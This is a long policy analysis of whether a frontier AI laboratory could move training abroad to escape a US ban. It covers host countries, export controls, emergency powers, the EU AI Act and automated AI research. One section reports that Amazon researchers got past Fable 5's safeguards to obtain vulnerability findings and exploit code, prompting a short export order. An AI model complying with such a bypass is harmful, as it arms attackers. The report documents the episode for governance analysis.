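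Neither country has a frontier laboratory. The UAE comes closer, with models such as Jais, from the Abu Dhabi company Core42, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. One of the Institute of Foundation Models' own researchers claims that it is about six months behind the American leaders. If that is accurate, the institute is roughly level with the best Chinese developers, and the UAE has people who could make good use of a relocated team's knowledge. The state oil company's choices are a reason for more caution. ADNOC has its own 70-billion-parameter language model, trained on decades of company data, but in November it agreed to use OpenAI's platform to coordinate its production and commercial work, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

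### American conditions on Gulf chips

The UAE got its access to chips by aligning more closely with the United States. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In July 2026 the Commerce Department rewarded it with a status that no other country in the Middle East has, including Israel and Saudi Arabia. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that the department cited the UAE's support for the American war against Iran.

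The rule, published as Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the campus project, and Core42. Their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win a new approval.
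- Eight companies with American headquarters, and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

Any other company, including Anthropic, would have to apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. Even exempt companies must still follow American rules on who may use the chips and for what.

These terms suit an American company that wants to run restricted work abroad far better than one that wants to escape American control. OpenAI can send chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence because its headquarters are in San Francisco, and it would probably lose that exemption if it moved its headquarters abroad. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in 2025, they said G42 would build the cluster and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would run it. G42 itself, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, may have to become an American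 company to keep its exemption.

Emirati companies are also buying chips for use in America. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026) describes an Abu Dhabi company that is installing 8,640 Nvidia chips in the United States, with plans for 16,000. The company is also installing 28 racks of newer equipment in the UAE.

### Data centres in a war

Gulf states used to advertise themselves as safe places to invest. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already attacked.

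Reuters reported in September that the UAE was likely to replace most of the single large campus with a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings, and backup power and cooling. The first phase was to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and Khazna says all its data centres kept running throughout the conflict.

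Spreading out the sites protects them but makes them less useful for the largest training runs. Each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting a cluster can reduce its performance. Dispersed sites would be better suited to serving customers or running many separate experiments. A laboratory considering moving its most valuable work would also have to judge whether the building would survive another round of fighting. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

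### Malaysia, Singapore and Canada

Malaysia and Singapore have already hosted the kind of work a restricted American laboratory might want to move. Singapore has more than 70 data centres, with a total capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts. Malaysia has cheaper electricity and is building quickly. Of its 27 new data centres, 16 are in Johor. But the capacity in both countries serves all kinds of customers, and most of it would not suit frontier training.

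Both countries have lost some of their appeal since November, because the new licence rule covers them and operators can no longer count on Chinese demand. Analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most, because it had gained the most from the building boom. An American laboratory might find space that Chinese customers had given up, and it would be exempt from the licence requirement because its headquarters is in the United States.

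| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Cheap, with new plants under construction | Cheap, but most data centres come late in the decade | Cheap, with rapid building in Johor | 1.6 gigawatts of data centres |
| Chips | Exemption for approved users | No general exemption | Licence needed unless the buyer has American headquarters | The same as Malaysia |
| Capital | Large state funds | Large state fund, with much of its money committed | Depends heavily on foreign companies | Large state funds |
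| Expertise | Several model developers | Would need to recruit heavily | Runs data centres for foreign developers | The same as Malaysia |
| Independence | Tied to Washington by chips and defence | Needs American chips | Needs American chips and has relied on Chinese customers | The same as Malaysia |

Canada has its own AI developer, Cohere, in Toronto. Its co-founder Nick Frosst said in a statement to NPR, republished by New England Public Media, that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of the few laboratories with the most computing, so at least one Canadian company has a motive to recruit from those laboratories. The US Commerce Department currently enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain groups of countries, which do not include Canada, so a company could send chips to Toronto more easily than to Abu Dhabi. This advantage would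 last only as long as the US government allowed it, and Redwood Research expects the government to block departures to allies as well.

### Whether any host is independent

Sceptics of relocation can fairly say that no country could supply a laboratory with frontier computing for years against Washington's wishes. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore all rely on chips that the United States can withhold. China comes closest to independence and has the money and researchers, but it is so short of advanced chips that its own developers rent a quarter of their computing abroad. An American laboratory that moved there would compete with those developers for scarce domestic computing, and the government would have strong preferences about what it built.

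The claim is weaker for chips that a host already has. The Commerce Department can refuse new shipments, but it cannot easily recover chips that have been delivered. When it confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies needed licences, it let data centres that had received chips without a licence keep using them until further notice. A host willing to defy Washington could keep using its chips without permission, at least until they needed parts and software updates that it could not get.

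Those chips would not keep a laboratory at the frontier for long. If the world's total computing grew 2.5-fold a year, a host with 5 per cent of it and no new deliveries would have less than 1 per cent after two years. But some restricted research needs much less than that. Take a system at the Sanders and Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and suppose that each of the 180,000 H100-equivalents in Stargate UAE's first phase delivers 40 per cent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

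- combined speed: 180,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- time to train a system at the bill's threshold: 10²⁵ ÷ (7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 140,000 seconds, or about a day and a half
- time for a system that needs 100 times as much: about five months

A single 200-megawatt site could therefore do a lot of work that the bill would ban in the United States, though it would be a poor base for competing with the largest laboratories. Whether such a site defeats the restriction depends on how large a system must be to be dangerous. If systems at the bill's threshold are dangerous, several countries already have enough chips to build them or soon will. If only much larger systems are dangerous, a restricting government can concentrate on a few very large sites.

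### What a host could lose

A government that can host the work may not want it. Most of what the UAE has gained in AI came through its relationship with Washington. If it took in a laboratory against American wishes, it would risk losing G42's exemption, which comes up for renewal in April 2027, and future chips for the rest of the campus. The same July rule gives the UAE easier access to American military equipment, which matters a great deal because Iran attacked the country this year. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are partners in the campus and would be under pressure to leave. The UAE has also pledged to invest more than $1 trillion in the United States, and the US government could freeze its assets there.

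In return, the UAE would get a laboratory that needed most of the country's AI chips and might return to the United States as soon as the American law changed. The UAE might prefer to hire some of the laboratory's researchers for its own institutes. That would attract less attention, and the country would keep the knowledge if the company left.

The UAE would have more reason to accept if the White House approved of the move, as it might if Congress had passed the ban over the president's veto. Accepting would then please the UAE's most important ally, and the exemptions for American companies already exist. But a data centre takes about two years to build, and a new president takes office in January 2029, so a host that started building in 2027 could finish just as the new administration withdrew that approval.

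Malaysia and Singapore have less to gain from taking sides. They have profited from serving both American and Chinese customers, and they have seen from the November rule how quickly the United States can penalise countries whose data centres it distrusts. They would probably accept ordinary American business but avoid any project that American officials had described as an escape from restrictions.

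Kazakhstan's experience also suggests that a host country can lose enthusiasm even without foreign pressure. Kazakhs had power cuts while most of the profits went to cryptocurrency miners. A frontier data centre also uses a lot of electricity and employs few people once it is built, and American states are already considering moratoriums on new ones. The Gulf governments can override such complaints more easily than Canada can, so they can build faster, but that power also makes them less attractive to a company that wants a predictable legal system.

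## How governments reach work done abroad

Even if a host country welcomes a company, other governments may control the chips, staff, money or customers it needs. The US government designed most of its extraterritorial tools to keep technology away from China, and they are much less suited to an American company that wants to work in an allied country.

### Chips and the foreign direct product rule

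The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain places or users. They apply when an item leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries, or is transferred within one. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sending advanced AI chips to about 40 countries required a licence until November 2026, in addition to the worldwide requirement for Chinese-owned companies.

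TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the United States can still control them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that depends on them, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States.

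In 2020 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a version of the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. It added another version for advanced computing chips in 2022 and two more in December 2024, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024)). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a covered chip stays covered when it is built into a foreign-made server.

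The rule binds even foreign companies with no office in the United States, and they mostly obey because BIS can cut off their American supplies.

But a chip covered by American export law needs a licence only for some destinations and users. Exports to ordinary customers in most allied countries don't need one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that even the November rule does not ban American chips in these countries' data centres.

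### Renting chips through the cloud

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. That gap in export controls let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. Senators who want to close it say that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on rented chips (Office of Senator McCormick (2025)).

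The Remote Access Security Act would provide that authority. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

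Meanwhile the November rule approaches the problem indirectly, by controlling chip shipments according to what the data centre will do with them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

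- one H100: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units
- chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders and Casar bill would apply. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could still run many useful experiments, but not a competitive frontier training run. It could not easily get around the threshold by renting a little at each of several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as a single pool.

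Suppliers also have to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide any, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight add that the rule covers customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a Chinese company.

None of this applies to an American developer, because the test is where the customer or its parent is headquartered. BIS could write a similar rule based on the type of training instead of the customer's nationality, but it would then need data centres to report what their customers were doing as well as who they were.

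### Rules for American people and investors

Some export rules apply to people instead of goods. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted what "US persons" could do to support advanced chipmaking in China, even where no product under US export controls was involved (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The term covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to keep working at a Chinese plant, even one equipped with Chinese tools.

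When BIS revised the rules in 2023, it tried to limit their effect on allies, saying it did not want to make it unduly hard for Americans to work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023)). An American who trained models for a Canadian company would be outside the present rules. Extending the rules to cover such work would be legally awkward, because the statute behind them allows controls on Americans' activities only in listed areas, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services. Even if extended, the rules would not stop a colleague who was never a US person from taking over the work.

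Outbound investment rules restrict the funding of work abroad. Since January 2025 the Treasury has made American investors report some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies, and has banned others, including stakes in a Chinese developer whose system took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 and extended it to several other adversaries, including Russia and Iran. An American company that set up a frontier laboratory in Shanghai would probably break these rules, but the same laboratory in Toronto would not.

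### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the broadest American law for reaching work done abroad. It lets the president respond to a foreign threat by blocking foreign transactions, which would include even a lease on a foreign data centre. Americans who break a blocking order can go to prison.

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A clause in the act allows the president to "regulate" importation, but Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the Court did not think regulating included taxing. The clause's eight other verbs, which include "block", "nullify" and "prohibit",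 don't let the president raise revenue either.

The Court's reasoning mostly helps a government that wants to stop a company from leaving. The Court wrote that the law's other verbs cover "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fairly describes forbidding an American laboratory to lease a data centre in Toronto. It also described tariffs as different in kind from the law's other powers, which supports Redwood Research's distinction between taxes and outright restrictions.

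The decision does give a company one argument. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. He counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in nearly 50 years. A company could argue that no president has used it to keep an American company's research at home either. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and presidents have always used the law to block transactions, whereas tariffs were a new use.

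The government might have more trouble meeting the requirement of a foreign threat, because if a company leaves over an American safety law, the danger comes from an American company. Officials would probably answer that the threat is foreign control of the technology, and courts have rarely questioned a president's judgement that an emergency exists.

The ruling also reduced the US government's leverage over host countries. A president can no longer use IEEPA to threaten an ally with immediate tariffs for accepting a relocated laboratory. Other statutes still permit tariffs, but they impose procedures and limits that IEEPA did not.

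### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The US government has used export law to control access to a particular frontier model only once, and it acted quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the order barring foreign nationals from using them arrived three days later. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

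The concern came from Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could do the same. According to Rozenshtein, however, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable.

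Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The letter cited the military-intelligence rule described earlier and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Harvard Law Review, it required a licence to send or take the models out of the country, or to release them to a foreign national in the United States. Export law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

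The department often sends private letters like this one, but they usually concern chip sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The legal dispute is over whether letting somebody use a model "releases" it. A user gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model's abilities through distillation should not make every answer an export of the model.

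Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter named the models themselves, and it is harder to see how the argument would justify cutting off a foreign accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet.

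No court settled the question while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). But the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The department said in its letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Lifting the controls does not prevent the department from imposing them again.

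By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing and research. So the government gained influence over the company's later conduct without winning in court.

The case shows that a government can shut off a model within hours when the company keeps the weights on its own servers and obeys. Shutting it off for only some people is much harder. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can open an account without stating their nationality, hide their location with common software, or have an American friend forward the answers. An order like this would achieve little once the weights were public, or once both the servers and the managers had left the country.

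### Selling into Europe, and carbon at the border

Europe has less control over chips, apart from the Dutch government's power over ASML's machines, but it has a large market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

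Some of these duties concern how a company trains its models abroad. The Act's preamble, for instance, says that developers should respect European copyright rules wherever the training takes place. OpenAI urged Britain not to extend its rules abroad in this way. A company that moved from California to Dubai would still have all these duties as long as it sold the same models in Paris.

However, the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A laboratory could train a dangerous system in Abu Dhabi and use it only to design the next one without having any obligations under the Act. A company can also release a weaker model in Europe, or none. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, but it can stop selling in Europe if it values those sales less than the forbidden research.

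Europe's carbon border charge works in a similar way and has a similar gap. Since January 2026 the charge has applied to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, according to the carbon dioxide released in making them. In simplified form, once Europe has phased out free permits for its own factories:

charge per tonne = emissions per tonne × (European carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)

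Suppose a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions, European permits cost €80 per tonne of emissions, and the producer has already paid €20 per tonne of emissions in its own country. The importer owes 2 × (80 − 20) = €120 per tonne of steel. A steel company that moved abroad to avoid the European carbon price would gain nothing on the steel it sold back to Europe.

The steelmaker would still gain on steel it sold outside Europe. A company with one clean mill and one dirty one can also send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel in other markets, without cutting emissions. An AI company would be doing much the same if it sold Europeans an approved model while keeping a forbidden one for its own researchers. The AI company would also be harder to catch, because an inspector can measure a mill's emissions but cannot tell from a finished model whether an AI system did the research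 behind it.

The United States could use its market more forcefully by barring any company that did restricted research anywhere from selling in the country. FATCA used foreign banks' need for American income in a similar way. But a ban would have little effect on a laboratory with enough money from a foreign government and nothing it wanted to sell.

### China's controls on technology and people

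China restricts the export of technology more directly. It keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a government licence. The restrictions cover selling or licensing a technology to foreigners as well as shipping it abroad. In August 2020, while the American government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, then needed the Chinese government's permission to include its most valuable software in any deal.

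The exit bans described earlier add a threat against individuals. A founder who moves a company's technology abroad in breach of the rules may be barred from leaving the country himself. The American government has no equally strong power over its own researchers. It can revoke a passport on national-security grounds in particular cases, but it has no general power to keep members of a profession in the country.

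Chinese controls work best on people and code that are still in China. They have little effect on a founder who sets up abroad from the start, or one who has already left with the technical knowledge. Beijing can still pressure anyone who has relatives, investors or staff in China, though that pressure is much harder to measure than a refused licence.

China has shown that other countries can copy the foreign direct product rule. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need its permission if they contained Chinese rare earths or were made using Chinese rare-earth processing methods. It suspended the measure a month later during a trade truce.

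### Where these powers fail

American courts can stop the government from using a national-security power as a punishment. Early in 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A federal court found that the label was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment and that the government had denied Anthropic due process (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026)). One reason was that, days before the department began to treat the company as a threat, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using powers that implied it was essential to national security.

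That case was separate from the June order, but it suggests that a government would have trouble defending a decision to block one critical company's move abroad while letting its rivals build in Malaysia. A consistent rule with published reasons would be much safer.

Free speech protections also limit governments' reach. American appeals courts disagree about when computer code counts as protected speech. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export controls on encryption software, and he won before an appeals court panel in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules, so the question stayed open. Model weights may be harder to defend as speech than source code, since nobody can read them. A research paper is much easier to defend, and export law already exempts published information. A laboratory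 that could not send its methods to Toronto could therefore publish them instead.

Allies may resist too. The EU and Canada have blocking laws that can forbid their companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. After the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU told European companies not to comply with the restored American sanctions. Many left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the American market. Redwood Research cites this episode as evidence that Washington can override its allies. This is good evidence for banks and large companies, but the threat of sanctions would put less pressure on a state-backed data centre that already had its chips and did no business in America.

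Heavy use of these powers also gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms export rules. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then sold satellites that it advertised as free of the controlled American components, so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. Congress relaxed the rules in 2012. Advanced chips are much harder than satellites to make without American technology, as China's slow progress shows, so it will probably be many years before companies can weaken these powers over AI in the same way.

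Weak enforcement is a more immediate problem. The smuggling estimates given earlier imply that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips reached China despite the controls. The November rule relies on foreign data centres to check who their customers really are, and some have a financial reason not to look closely. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or have companies put on a trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

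### Moving a training run to Toronto

Suppose Congress bans AI training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, but the law does not mention conduct abroad. A company in San Francisco decides to do its next training run in Toronto and keep everything else where it is.

| What the company does | Lever that might apply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases space in a Canadian data centre | IEEPA | Lawful unless the president declares an emergency and blocks the deal |
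| Invests in the site | Outbound investment rules | They do not cover Canada |
| Ships new chips there from Taiwan | Foreign direct product rule | American law covers the chips, but they ordinarily need no licence for Canada |
| Rents chips already in Canada | November rule and the Remote Access Security Act | The rule covers only customers from restricted countries, and the act is still a bill |
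| Copies its current weights to Toronto | A letter like the one in June | No listed control, but a letter could require a licence at once |
| Directs the run from San Francisco | The ban itself | Depends on how Congress worded it |
| Sells the finished model in Europe | EU AI Act | Applies once the model is on the market |

By default, then, the company could do almost all of this without asking anyone's permission. The government has the power to stop it at several points, but an official has to decide to use that power each time.

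Whether a ban reached work done abroad would depend mostly on its wording. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If a company's engineers in California trained a model in Toronto, the company would argue that the training took place in Canada, and the government would respond that the engineers gave every instruction from California. Congress could avoid that argument by binding American companies and citizens wherever they act, as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act does for bribery. It could also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, as American sanctions on Cuba already do.

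The company would then have to give up its American headquarters and owners to escape. It would lose the privileges the chip rules give American companies, and a president who wanted to stop it would have much stronger grounds to treat it as a foreign threat.

Canada's government could also refuse to host the project, or use its blocking law to order the data centre to ignore American instructions. It used that law in the 1990s in response to the American embargo on Cuba. Under such an order, the data centre's owner would have to choose between breaking Canadian law and risking its supply of American chips.

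A company that rents chips abroad could finish a training run before the government learns of it. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 29 days. In June the government acted three days after Anthropic released its models, but a public launch and a report from Amazon had alerted it. It would have neither during a month-long run on rented chips in another country, and the November rule does not require anyone to report an American customer's training run in Canada.

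## Whether research run by AI systems moves more easily

A company that rents chips in Toronto still needs people to design the training run and interpret the results. If AI systems did most of that work, fewer people would have to emigrate for a project to restart abroad, and much of what the people who stayed behind knew could be transferred as weights and code. Automation would therefore weaken one barrier to research flight, but it would also make a laboratory more dependent on chips, which are much harder to move than files.

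### Copying a laboratory's knowledge

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second:

- size of the file: 10¹² parameters × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits
- time to copy it: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, lists one with 2.4 trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. At one byte per parameter, those weights would take 32 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and a model of 10 trillion parameters would take a little over two hours. Moving several hundred employees and their families would take months. Building a large data centre takes close to two years, about 80,000 times as long as copying a one-terabyte file over the same connection.

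A laboratory's staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as why a certain kind of experiment keeps failing. AI systems are starting to supply some of this knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several of the company's teams have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year because coding agents (AI systems that do programming tasks) are good at solving these problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. A copy of such an agent, together with the company's code, could give a small group abroad help that once required experienced colleagues.

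A team could be much more likely to re-form abroad if it needed fewer people. In the earlier example, where each member of a 31-person core team had a 10 per cent chance of leaving the country, it was very unlikely that more than half would leave. If automation meant that any five of them could restart the project, the chance of at least five leaving would be about 19 per cent.

### How far automation has gone

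Anthropic measures its own automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading is level 4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, Claude does large chunks of the work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

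Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude helped to produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude judged the level of automation. The index doesn't show how many employees the company could do without.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation now uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. It therefore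 doesn't show that a laboratory of 1,000 people could do the same work with about 240. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The most thorough outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. It found that AI mostly assisted the researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.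 Employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but these estimates carried little weight because they had answered quickly and individual speed does not measure the speed of the whole company.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave commercial sensitivity as one reason. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, some of the most valuable knowledge would fit in a document that a departing researcher could take abroad, even without the weights.

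Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met an internal threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this statement on what it expects from future models and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

AI systems have had mixed results in tests of whole research projects. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an automated system that thought of research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main event. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

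In late 2026, a relocated frontier project would probably still need a substantial human team. It may need one until AI systems learn to choose good experiments. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected coming up with research ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, the few people with good judgement will become more important to a project, and a country that wants to host one will have more reason to recruit them.

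### Compute for the researchers and their experiments

Automated research needs compute for running the AI researchers and more for the experiments they design. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a leading company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI system uses roughly 5 × 10⁵ tokens on a task that takes a person a working day:

number of AI researchers = 10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million

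The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, so it ranges from 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. It assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, could run 200,000 to 20 million if it devoted the same share of its chips to the task. A relocated laboratory with a single data centre of that size would therefore have more researchers than any human laboratory employs.

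They might have too few chips for their experiments, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments. OpenAI used most of its compute this way in 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis listed in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). OpenAI expects that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

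Whitfill and Wu tested how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they found that researchers and compute could hardly replace each other at all. In the extreme case:

speed of research = the smaller of (researchers, compute), each as a multiple of a normal laboratory's

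If compute limits the speed of research, a laboratory abroad with 1,000 times the usual number of researchers and a tenth of the usual compute would work at a tenth of the usual speed. If small experiments can show what will work in large models, the extra researchers could make up for much of the missing compute. Whitfill and Wu, who had limited data, treat the question as open, and Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed.

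METR's findings offer only weak support for the second possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that forecast. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a laboratory that the US government had cut off from new chips.

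Better software could partly compensate for such a cut-off. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. At that rate, in two years the same chips could train a system that would take about 40 times as many today. An isolated site would probably improve more slowly, because past improvements came from companies whose compute was growing quickly. Foreign rivals with better access to chips would also benefit from any improvements they made or learned of.

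Full automation could speed up these improvements. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years, less time than it takes to build a large data centre. A relocated laboratory with enough chips to begin could then make substantial progress before a government persuaded the host country to intervene. However, the estimate does not account for limits on compute, and it depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. The data from two of the three areas of AI research studied are also consistent with progress slowing down.

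A large training run needs its chips in one place, but AI systems researching separate problems could use rented chips at many smaller, less conspicuous sites. In August, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A government looking for automated research might therefore miss the experiments that prepare for a large training run and notice only the run itself, much later.

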